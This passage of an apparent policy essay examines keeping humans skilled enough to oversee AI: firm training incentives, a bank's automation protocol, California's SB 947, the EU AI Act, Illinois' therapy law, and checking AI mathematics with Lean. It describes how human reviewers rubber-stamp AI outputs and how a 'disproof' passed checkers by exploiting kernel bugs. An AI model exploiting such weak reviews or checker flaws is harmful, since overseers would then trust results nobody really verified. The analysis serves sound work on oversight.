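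Singh and colleagues add a second firm to their model so that workers can choose between two employers paying the same wage. If workers care little about how much a job will teach them, the firms invest no more in skill than a single firm would, and usually less, as Becker predicted. If workers care a lot, a firm can attract them by offering work that builds skill. This can raise investment, but it also changes which workers receive it. A single firm involves its least skilled workers most, since they are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. Competing firms may favour workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, because extra skill raises those workers' future wages most. Beginners could then miss the practice that would have made them experts.

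Two identical firms can also end up behaving differently. In one numerical example, one firm involves its workers fully and the other not at all, and the second benefits from skilled workers who move to it from the first. The firm that trained nobody earns 7.732 per worker, while the firm that did the training earns 7.465. The difference is under 4%, but it rewards a firm for not training, and a rule that applied to both firms would remove it.

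Some companies already require staff to practice without AI. Shell has early-career employees frame a problem before they use AI, according to a report that Singh and colleagues cite. In a survey they also mention, about half of the business leaders had noticed a loss of skill among staff, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. These are impressions, not test results, but they suggest that managers are aware of the problem, at least while AI still fails often enough for them to notice it.

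### A bank's protocol for deciding

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish bank, proposes a procedure for deciding whether to automate a role before a company commits itself. Each role goes through five checks in order. The first is whether automation would cut costs by at least 15%. The other four each score the role from 0 to 1 on a different risk, and a score of 0.70 or more on any of them rules out full automation.

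The first two risks are losing know-how that nobody has written down and losing the ability to cope when systems fail. If a role scores too high on either, it stays with a person. If it scores too high on regulatory risk, the AI does the work under human supervision. If the risk is to public trust or staff morale, a person decides with the AI's help. A role that passes every check can still be placed under human supervision if its weighted average risk reaches 0.60.

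The know-how score gives 40% weight to how hard the judgment is to write down, 30% to how hard it would be to rebuild, and 30% to how much depends on it. In the worked examples, automation would halve the cost of all four roles. The procedure automates invoice entry, which has a know-how score of zero, but keeps people in charge of senior software architecture reviews, which score 0.80. It keeps people sorting incoming technical incidents because the resilience risk is 0.82, and it gives managers AI help with coaching. A strict ability test would have barred the AI from all four roles. The 15% threshold would also rule out the $19 surveying machine, which saves 5% on each task, while the $1 machine would pass and move on to the other checks.

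Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also watch for what they call automation debt, where many small decisions leave nobody who can run the whole process. Their procedure issues a warning when machines do at least 80% of a process by time, unless regulations require a person to be involved at some point. That exception is too generous, because such a requirement, like a crew rule, ensures only that a person is present.

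The scores are also less objective than they look. The weights and thresholds came from discussions within the lab and are not the bank's official policy. Several inputs are managers' ratings from one to five, so two managers could score the same job differently. A study comparing the scores with the results of past decisions had produced no findings by July 2026. None of the scored questions covers whether doing the job prepares people for a senior role. Invoice entry may involve no special know-how, but a company that automates it could later find that its accountants have no experience with invoice problems.

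### Which market failure, and which remedy

The Santander procedure is voluntary, and the managers most eager to cut costs have the least reason to adopt it. Firms would let skills fade even in a well-functioning market, so skill loss alone doesn't justify a law. The economists' arguments suggest several stronger justifications, which call for different remedies.

If the problem is that tax law and the wish to weaken workers' bargaining power lead to too much automation, a tax change is a reasonable answer. In the surveying example, a tax of $2 on each automated task would make the $19 machine more expensive than a worker but leave the $1 machine well worth buying. The robot tax that Bill Gates has suggested would similarly raise the cost of machines. But a tax is least effective at protecting oversight. It discourages firms from using mediocre machines but not excellent ones, which give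 them the least reason to maintain human skill. A company could also pay the tax and still give its staff no practice.

A second problem is harm to people outside the firm. When a hospital's AI misses a tumour, most of the harm falls on the patient. Liability would make the hospital pay for that harm and let it choose between a better AI, more checks and better-trained staff. One advantage is that a court would not need to know how much practice a radiologist needs. Liability works poorly when victims can't trace the harm, as with a cancer that appears two years after a clear scan, or when the damage exceeds the firm's assets. It also leaves the training problem partly unsolved, since a firm could still hire staff whom a rival had trained.

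A practice floor fits the training problem best. If every employer has to provide practice, none gains by leaving it to the others, and workers who change jobs bring skills that their new employers would otherwise have had to build. Public subsidies for training would also help and would cost employers less, but they pay for courses and may not change what people do at work. A floor also protects against rare disasters that liability cannot cover. But somebody has to set the minimum, and setting it too high would waste skilled people's time on work that machines do better.

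A floor for every job would be wasteful. It makes sense only where a person is the last safeguard, errors can badly hurt outsiders, and there is no time to retrain staff after a failure. Lawmakers could identify such jobs by asking two of the Santander questions: whether a manual backup exists, and how many hours the service can be down. A hospital's emergency scans, for example, cannot wait until Monday the way invoice entry usually can.

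## Laws that reserve decisions or jobs for people

So far, lawmakers writing rules for AI have done more to keep a person involved than to maintain that person's skills. Some rules only require someone to be present, as when railroads satisfy crew rules by putting a second person in the cab. Others require a person to judge the case before anything happens. A few require someone skilled enough to tell when the machine is wrong. The differences matter because a person can be present without deciding anything, or decide without knowing whether the machine is right.

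None of the laws below applies the strict ability test. They all let machines do some work that people can do.

### California's law on automated firing

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. It covers programs that turn data into a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment, if the result materially affects people. From 1 July 2027, an employer's duties will depend on how heavily it relies on such a program when disciplining or firing someone. The signed text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

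| How far the employer relies on the program | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Solely | The employer may not do this |
| Primarily | A person must corroborate the decision, and the employee must receive a written notice |
| Less than primarily | No corroboration or notice |

To corroborate the program's output, the reviewer can use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not base the decision on it.

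When the employer tells the employee about the decision, it must also provide the notice as a separate document in plain language. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on a program and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. It must also name someone to contact and state that the employer may not retaliate. The employee can then ask for a description of the personal data the program used.

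The weak point is a phrase that lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a program recommends firing a warehouse worker because her scanner recorded too few items. Her manager opens the scanner log, sees the low number and confirms the decision. If the scanner was faulty, the manager has repeated the program's mistake. Gan and Gan's formula for adding up two reviewers fails in this case because the person and the machine rely on the same evidence. A manager who talked to the worker's supervisor might have found the fault.

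An earlier version of the bill would have prevented this. It required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also cut workers' right to sue under the bill and their right to a copy of the last 12 months of their data. Legislators replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", the usual term for shutting a driver or courier out of an app, so many gig workers probably fall outside the law.

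SB 947 is narrower partly because of an earlier veto. In October 2025, Newsom rejected SB 7, a bill by the same senator, Jerry McNerney, that also covered hiring and promotion, according to HR Dive. In his veto message, published in the California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), Newsom objected that the bill required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to its ban on using customer ratings as the main input to a program, and wanted to see first how well the state's forthcoming privacy regulations worked. SB 947 leaves out hiring and promotion, requires a notice only after a decision that relied primarily on a program, and lets reviewers use customer reviews as supporting evidence.

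The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Once they show that an employer used a program to make a decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. This is sensible, since the employer holds the records. The clause covers "a disciplinary or deactivation decision" but not termination. That looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might interpret the clause to include firing.

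The harder problem is finding violations. An employer that says its manager merely considered the score does not have to notify the employee, so an employee whose manager actually followed the score may never learn that a program was involved. The civil penalty is also only $500 per violation. If a careful review takes $100 of a manager's time, an employer saves money by skipping it unless it expects a penalty in at least one case in five. Punitive damages and legal fees could change that calculation in cases that reach court.

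SB 947 ensures that a person makes the decision when an employer admits to relying primarily on a program, since the reviewer can block the dismissal. But the law doesn't guarantee a skilled reviewer, because it requires no training or experience of the job and sets no minimum time for the review. It may also let existing skill fade, because a manager who only confirms scores gets little practice at judging work. Supervisors' evaluations could expose a bad score, but only while supervisors still form their own opinions.

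### The EU's oversight articles

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring skill. Its oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, including AI used in hiring and firing, credit scoring, education and border control. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not prevent it.

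Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article specifies how much competence is necessary, how to test it or how overseers should maintain it. A bank could appoint an experienced loan officer as its overseer and then leave her approving the AI's decisions for ten years. A regulator could argue that she must stay competent throughout, and technical standards may eventually supply some detail. But the Act itself does not require anything like the yearly operating tests that American reactor operators take.

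Article 14 is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. These separate checks are closer to independent evidence than California's corroboration is, but both people may be relying on the same blurred photograph.

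Neither oversight article applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those sections contain both articles. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028.

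In the meantime, Europeans have some protection under the EU's general data protection law. Since 2018, it has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Like SB 947, this provision covers only decisions that rely solely on automation, and it does not require the person involved to be good at the task.

### Illinois reserves therapy for licensed people

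Illinois went further in August 2025 by reserving a whole service for people. Its law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, is meant to ensure that "qualified, licensed, or certified professionals" deliver therapy. Without a licensed professional's involvement, AI may do only administrative and supplementary work, which excludes therapeutic conversations with clients, according to Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025).

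The Illinois law resembles the strict ability test more than the other laws do, since it keeps a machine out of a task because people should do it. But it departs from that test by letting AI write appointment reminders, which a therapist can write herself. Illinois restricted AI in the part of the job where it thought an unqualified provider could do harm.

Therapists who hold every session themselves stay in practice, which also prepares them to check a machine's work. The law allows AI to draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. A therapist who has spent ten hours with a client knows things about him that the program may not, so she can notice when a plan doesn't suit him. The manager with the scanner log has no such advantage. Of the three laws, this one therefore does the most to ensure that the human is skilled. But a licence mainly proves that a therapist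 was once qualified, and she could still approve a plan without reading it.

Besides protecting skill, the law is meant to protect "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers", according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). The law hurts people who can't find or afford a therapist and might have got some help from a program. How much they lose depends on how good the programs are, and on whether they would otherwise have seen a therapist or nobody.

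The state's licensing department can investigate suspected violations and impose fines of up to $10,000, according to IDFPR (2025). It can easily find a company that advertises an AI therapist, but it will have much more trouble detecting when an ordinary chatbot gives someone advice that a therapist might give, such as how to cope with a divorce.

### Whether reviewers change the outcome

California and the EU both assume that a person who looks at a machine's output will catch its mistakes. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies on how governments should oversee algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required officials to play a meaningful part in the decision.

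Green concluded that people largely cannot do what these policies expect of them. In the research he drew on, people often followed bad advice, and when they overruled an algorithm they often made the decision worse. He also argued that the policies themselves cause harm. They let an agency defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and that official then takes the blame for a mistake the agency or the software's supplier could have prevented.

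Green compared the 41 policies with existing experiments and field studies. His review shows that governments had required this kind of oversight without good evidence that it works. He did not measure how the policies worked in practice, so the review can't show how often reviewers in a given office fail.

Newer experiments have had similar results. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose among job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose equally qualified applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured one race, participants chose applicants of that race up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters, and since the applicants were equally qualified, following the AI may have seemed harmless.

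*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending decisions. Despite their experience, they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. People like these would be the natural choice for the overseers that Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires.

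Neither experiment shows that oversight must fail. A reviewer who sees one applicant at a time can hardly detect a bias that shows up only across hundreds of decisions, but someone looking at the totals could find it quickly.

### What better-designed oversight would need

A reviewer needs evidence that the program has not already used. In the warehouse case, that means reading the worker's record and talking to her supervisor. The reviewer should also write down a provisional view before seeing the program's recommendation, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for people who oversee agents. Rejecting a recommendation must not take much more work than approving it. If a manager can approve a dismissal with one click but has to write two pages to reject it, most recommendations will probably go through.

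Employers would also have to check whether the reviews work. The share of recommendations that reviewers reject is a poor measure, because it doesn't show how many errors they missed. If reviewers reject ten of the 1,000 dismissals a program recommends, they may have caught every error, or as many as 200 of the recommendations may have been wrong. Planting errors, as Gan and Gan suggest for testing reviewers, would help show how many they catch, provided nobody acted on the planted recommendations.

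Green proposes that governments do much of this before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case before approval. This puts responsibility on the institution, which can look at thousands of decisions together and refuse to buy a bad system. But a single approval would have the same gap as Article 26, because the software may change and the reviewers' skill may fade. The agency would therefore have to repeat the tests.

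Modest amendments could add most of these measures to SB 947. Restoring the independent investigation would help most. The state could also require large employers to report how many recommendations their reviewers rejected and how many planted errors they caught. Managers could still use the software, but each dismissal would take longer.

### Bill Gates's "Human Reserved" jobs

In an essay published on 26 August 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates predicts that AI will eliminate many jobs for good and proposes that societies set some entire jobs aside as "Human Reserved". HRD's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work* quotes his comparison with nature reserves, where people could build but choose not to. A job would stay reserved until society decided otherwise, regardless of what machines or people could do.

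Gates's most personal example is the team that cared for his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), he recalls that they knew when his father was hungry even if he couldn't tell them. He puts childcare and jury duty in the same category, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Human reserved’*. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, he adds the example of a robot telling a patient that a disease is incurable. He sees no technical obstacle to this but thinks it should not happen.

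He would reserve other jobs for economic reasons, and perhaps only for a time. A 55-year-old who has always worked in construction can't easily start again in elder care, so a government might phase in AI over years or decades. In education and mental health care, a person would be in charge and use AI to do more, which is close to what Illinois already requires of therapists.

These reasons have little to do with oversight. Jury duty is the clearest example, since it reserves a decision for people who need no special skill. Gates expects companies to stop supervising AI once it does a job with almost no errors, and he lists assessing loan applications and triaging patients among the tasks that AI will take on. Unnoticed mistakes in that work could do serious harm, so a rule meant to protect oversight would probably reserve those tasks first.

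Reserving jobs for people who can't retrain would do especially little to preserve skill in the long run. It might protect a builder's job until he retires, much as American railroads let firemen's jobs disappear when the people holding them left. But his skill would be lost when he retired unless employers also took on apprentices.

Gates acknowledges that he does not yet know who should choose the reserved jobs, what criteria to use, how to stop companies from using robots anyway, or what happens when countries reserve different work. TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI* (2026) also notes that he gives no detailed process. Differences between countries are less of a problem for care, which is hard to import, than for manufactured goods, which foreign factories that use robots could sell more cheaply.

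Choosing the jobs would be harder, because every profession has a reason to ask for protection. When Illinois announced its therapy law, the state branch of the social workers' association praised it as a win for "professional integrity". The association may well be right about patient safety, but its members also gain from less competition. People who need the service may not want the job protected, since a family that can't find a carer might prefer a robot to having no one.

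### How much a robot tax would do

Gates also wants to tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill usage. An American employer pays payroll taxes on a worker's wages but can usually deduct the price of a robot at once, so the tax system favours the robot. Gates argues that a tax would slightly slow the replacement of workers and fund retraining and a stronger safety net. He says that critics who call this inefficient overlook the value of work to individuals and society, and that a society made richer by AI can afford some inefficiency.

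Gates's own example suggests that a modest robot tax would do little. In it, a robot that costs $10 an hour replaces a worker paid $20 an hour. With the employer's 7.65% share of the main federal payroll taxes, the worker costs about $21.53 an hour. Taxed at the same rate, the robot would cost $10.77, still only half as much. Making the two equally expensive would take a tax of about 115% on the robot.

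The case for a modest tax therefore rests mostly on the money it would raise. Etzioni, in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, agrees with Gates that AI reduces the wages that are taxed to fund the safety net, but he rejects most of Gates's remedies. A tax high enough to save jobs would also fall on useful machines that replace nobody. Gates would exempt uses that make medicine and education cheaper, but an AI tutor can make education cheaper either by helping a teacher or by replacing her. Tax officials would have to decide which the tutor was doing, or exempt both uses.

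## Checking AI mathematics that people could not produce

The strongest objection to the strict ability test builds on Bainbridge's "impossible task". The test gives machines the work that people are least able to check. People can't check this work by redoing it, as a radiologist can when she doubts a program's reading of an X-ray.

The objection assumes that people check work mainly by redoing it. Mathematics is a good test of that assumption because in 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

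### What AI proved in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

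The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the 722 papers came with some code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, but these three did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean. Nobody could have read most of the papers by then, so the three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many errors remain.

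In November a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Its system ran a non-public Anthropic model, according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are zeros and ones and whose output stays between 0 and 1. If the output varies noticeably, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. The proof shows this influence is at least about 1/*d*⁶, where *d* is the polynomial's degree. It follows that on most random inputs, an ordinary computer can answer a yes-or-no question without looking at the data dramatically more times than a quantum computer does.

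Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, had not yet understood the AI proof when he wrote about it in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof with some more years, so "beyond human ability" here means only that nobody had proved the conjecture yet.

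### Finding an answer and checking it

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes. A person could find them by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed on the 24th prime, 89. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes only one multiplication.

The gap between the work of finding a number's factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two 150-digit primes by the school method takes 22,500 small multiplications, which a computer does instantly. Finding those primes from their product by trial division would take more than 10¹⁴⁶ divisions. Better methods need far fewer steps, but factoring the product is still vastly harder than multiplying the primes. A person can check the factors by multiplying them, without knowing how to find them.

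How people can check an AI's mathematical result depends on the kind of result. One multiplication can check the claimed factors of a large number, but a claim that the number has no factors other than 1 and itself needs a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes a famous problem with both kinds of answer. Since the late 1960s, computer scientists had wondered how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers must grow with *n*. The school method takes about *n*³ steps. In October OpenAI showed that the power could be reduced to 2.25, which it could do by giving a method. In November it proved that no method can go lower. Nobody can try every possible method, so the only way to check the second result is to check the proof.

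A proof is a chain of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by accepted rules. Finding the chain may take an idea that nobody has had before, but checking it takes only the rules and enough patience to apply them to every step.

### How a proof checker works

Lean supplies the patience. A slide by its creator, Leonardo de Moura, uses the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. In Lean, a number *n* is odd if there is some whole number *k* for which *n* = 2*k* + 1. To prove that *n*² is odd too, somebody has to supply a number that plays the part of *k* for the square. The right choice is 2*k*² + 2*k*, because

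(2*k* + 1)² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1

Lean confirms that the two sides are equal and accepts the theorem. If the author had offered 2*k*² + *k* instead, the two sides would differ and Lean would reject the proof. Lean runs the same check whether the author is a professor or a language model.

A small part of Lean, called the kernel, does the final check. The rest of Lean can be large and complicated, because a mistake there will at worst produce a proof that the kernel rejects. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, gives this as the reason for keeping the kernel small.

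Writing formal proofs used to be extremely slow. People spent about 20 work-years on one for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Checking them is even faster. One recent checker takes about 100 seconds to get through Lean's main library, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems by more than 700 contributors (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). But when Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the Fermat proof, his own computer ran out of memory, and he could not vouch for any of it until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

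Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an old puzzle about sequences of numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. It also passed nanoda, a separately written checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that the main one had missed. But according to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the disproof needed two unrelated bugs. It passed only a week-old copy of nanoda, and the up-to-date version should have rejected it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report.

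A newer checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that the mathematics it accepts is consistent. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Anthropic's Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Aaronson credits the Riemann proof partly to Anthropic, so the check may not look fully independent. But Lean's original kernel, which is older than these models, confirmed the proof that con-leche is consistent. People can also run the Riemann proof through checkers that Claude had no part in.

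### Whether the theorem says what people meant

A proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement is the one people care about. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The code looks right, but the theorem as written is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean would at least reject any proof of that version. The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it can make a theorem trivially true. For example, Lean would accept a trivial proof of a claim about all numbers that are both above and below 5, because no such numbers exist.

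Around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in the OpenAI release had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Xena expected the release to pass the remaining tests but noted that nobody had yet run them all systematically.

Reading a theorem's statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the proof's success is the best evidence that the definitions are right. That is reasonable here, because a wrong definition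 would probably have made the list wrong and therefore impossible to prove. A successful proof would be much weaker evidence if a wrong definition could make the theorem easier to prove.

Later theorems will inherit any errors in the libraries of formalized mathematics they build on. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), seven formalization experts, including Avigad and Buzzard, welcome AI's help but warn that rushing to formalize everything would probably do "lasting damage".

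A correct Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, argue that the Lean version of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not follow the written argument. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds, but anyone who studies the written proof to learn why it holds may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

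The Lean manual recommends a procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI output. A person first writes the statement in a separate file. The AI then supplies a proof, and a tool called comparator confirms that it proves exactly that statement, adds no assumptions and passes checks by several proof-checking kernels. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, but they can leave checking the proof to the computer.

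The strict ability test would hinder this checking. People can write formal proofs by hand, as they did for the Kepler conjecture, so the test would let an AI prove a new theorem but arguably forbid it to put the proof into a form a computer can check. It would also stop mathematicians from using AI to formalize their own papers, as Taylor does to improve his research (*Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026). And the test would be hard to enforce, because a finished proof doesn't show whether a person or an AI found it.

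### Where no check arrives in time

Most fields have nothing like Lean. Suppose an AI predicts that a new drug will do no serious harm to people who take it for 20 years. Doctors can't reliably predict this themselves, so the task would go to the AI under the ability test. But they could check the AI's prediction only by waiting.

A clinical trial can miss rare or delayed harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including even one such case, assuming the harm appears before the trial ends. Some harms take a generation to appear. American doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women for about three decades before researchers linked it, in 1971, to a rare cancer in the women's daughters.

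Regulators could test the AI on old drugs whose late effects are now known. This would be worth doing, but the model may have read about those drugs in training, and a new drug may work differently. A pharmacologist could still look for gaps in the AI's reasoning and data. Her judgment matters more than a mathematician's does in checking a proof, because she has no equivalent of a proof assistant's kernel to catch the errors she misses.

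AI work beyond human ability is therefore safe to rely on when people can check the answer before acting on it, without trusting the machine that produced it, and understand the question well enough to know that the check settles it. The ability test measures only whether people could have done the work themselves, which is a separate matter.

| Task | Can people do it? | Can they check an answer promptly? | Ability test |
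|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring 8,633 | Yes | Yes | Forbids AI |
| Reading a mammogram | Yes | Partly; a missed cancer may take two years to appear | Forbids AI |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Nobody had | Yes, once someone has verified the formal statement | Allows AI |
| Predicting a drug's effects in 20 years | Not reliably | No | Allows AI |

The objection holds for the last row but not for the drug row above it, because regulators could treat the AI's prediction as a guess, introduce the drug gradually and follow patients for years.

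### Whether mathematicians will keep the skill to judge

Nobody appears to have measured whether mathematicians lose skill when AI does the proving. Aaronson says he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture, but he doesn't blame AI. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes that mathematicians have long relied on each other because no one can personally verify every result.

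People who check AI mathematics now most need to understand what a theorem says and what follows from it. After the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture came out, a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out one kind of quantum advantage, as he and Ambainis had conjectured, and does not affect the best-known quantum algorithm for factoring. Lean could not have prevented this misunderstanding, because it checks whether a proof is correct, and this one was.

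People have usually gained that understanding by trying to prove things. Some graduate students built their whole research programmes around the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and proved many special cases of it. If an AI settles such problems first, students will have less reason to spend years on them. This could lead to never-skilling, as in the trial where programmers who let an assistant write everything learned little about a new library.

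Mathematics has some advantages over programming here. Students already learn by proving theorems that others proved long ago, and these exercises remain good practice even if a machine could do them quickly. Researchers can also learn from the AI's proofs. Four researchers have written an exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, much as the more successful programmers in that trial questioned the assistant until they understood its code. OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding major AI results. Researchers may not have enough time, though. Aaronson says he is fatigued by the stream of solutions and wonders when, if ever, anyone will be able to digest them.

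Requiring a minimum amount of practice without AI would take little effort. Universities could have students prove theorems in supervised exams without AI, as many already do, and test whether they can read formal statements. An examiner could mix correct statements with faulty ones, such as a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude zero, and see which students notice.

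## Applying the rule to general-purpose models

An autopilot only flies and a mammography program only reads mammograms, so a regulator who wants to restrict one of them knows what it will do. A general-purpose model can attempt most kinds of mental work, from searching for a proof that mathematicians have failed to find for decades to correcting a student's spelling. A strict ability test would allow the first and forbid the second, so someone would have to judge, for every request, whether people could do the work.

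### Ten thousand contracts by morning

Suppose a company is about to buy a rival and wants to know by morning whether any of the rival's 10,000 contracts could cost it money. A contract lawyer charges $100 an hour and needs half an hour per contract, or 5,000 hours in total. An AI model can go through them all overnight. The table applies the ability test to this made-up job, using different people as the standard of human ability.

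| People compared with the AI | Terms | Can they do it? | May the AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | No deadline | No, most would miss the risky clauses | Yes |
| One contract lawyer | No deadline | Yes, in about two and a half years | No |
| One contract lawyer | Ten hours | No, she would finish 20 | Yes |
| 500 contract lawyers | Ten hours | Yes | No |
| 500 contract lawyers | Ten hours and a budget of $50,000 | No, they would cost $500,000 | Yes |
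| Ten contract lawyers with software that picks out the 200 unusual contracts | Ten hours | Yes | No |

The AI and the contracts are the same in every row, but the verdict changes because "people can do it" doesn't specify who the people are, what help they have, how long they get or how much they may cost.

Researchers who compare AI with people face the same questions and answer them differently. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide mental ability into ten areas, such as memory, reasoning and social understanding. For each area, they propose reporting the share of people a model outperforms in a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used skilled professionals with about five years' experience. They succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks,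 so even a rule based on experts would need to specify how often experts must succeed at a task to count as able to do it.

A standard based on average adults would permit far too much automation, since most adults can't review a contract or read an X-ray. Experts are a better standard for a rule about oversight because they do the checking, but the choice of expert also matters. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people and an AI each built software agents for business tasks. The AI did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks, but neither the people nor the AI were consistently ahead.

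Whether a task counts as beyond human ability can also depend on which tools people may use. Margondai and colleagues describe a test on 304 difficult medical cases in which an AI system was right at least 80% of the time and 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues, which they could do in a hospital.

A stranger problem arises if a regulator's human standard includes people who use AI, like those in *AppSci-Bench*, who could use Anthropic's Claude as a coding assistant. Each better assistant would expand what "people" can do, and the ability test would then forbid AI to do those things alone. In *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI with experts at planning research, the experts had an AI to write their code but had to design the experiments and interpret the results themselves. A regulator could divide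 tasks similarly, but would first have to decide which part of each job is the skill worth protecting.

Time limits matter just as much. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on research-engineering tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the AI. *PaperBench* (2025) found a similar reversal when people and OpenAI's o1 model tried to reproduce published AI research, with o1 leading early on and people overtaking it after 24 hours. Both comparisons used models that are now long out of date, and current ones would probably keep their lead for longer. A regulator would still have to choose a time limit, and a short limit would favour AI.

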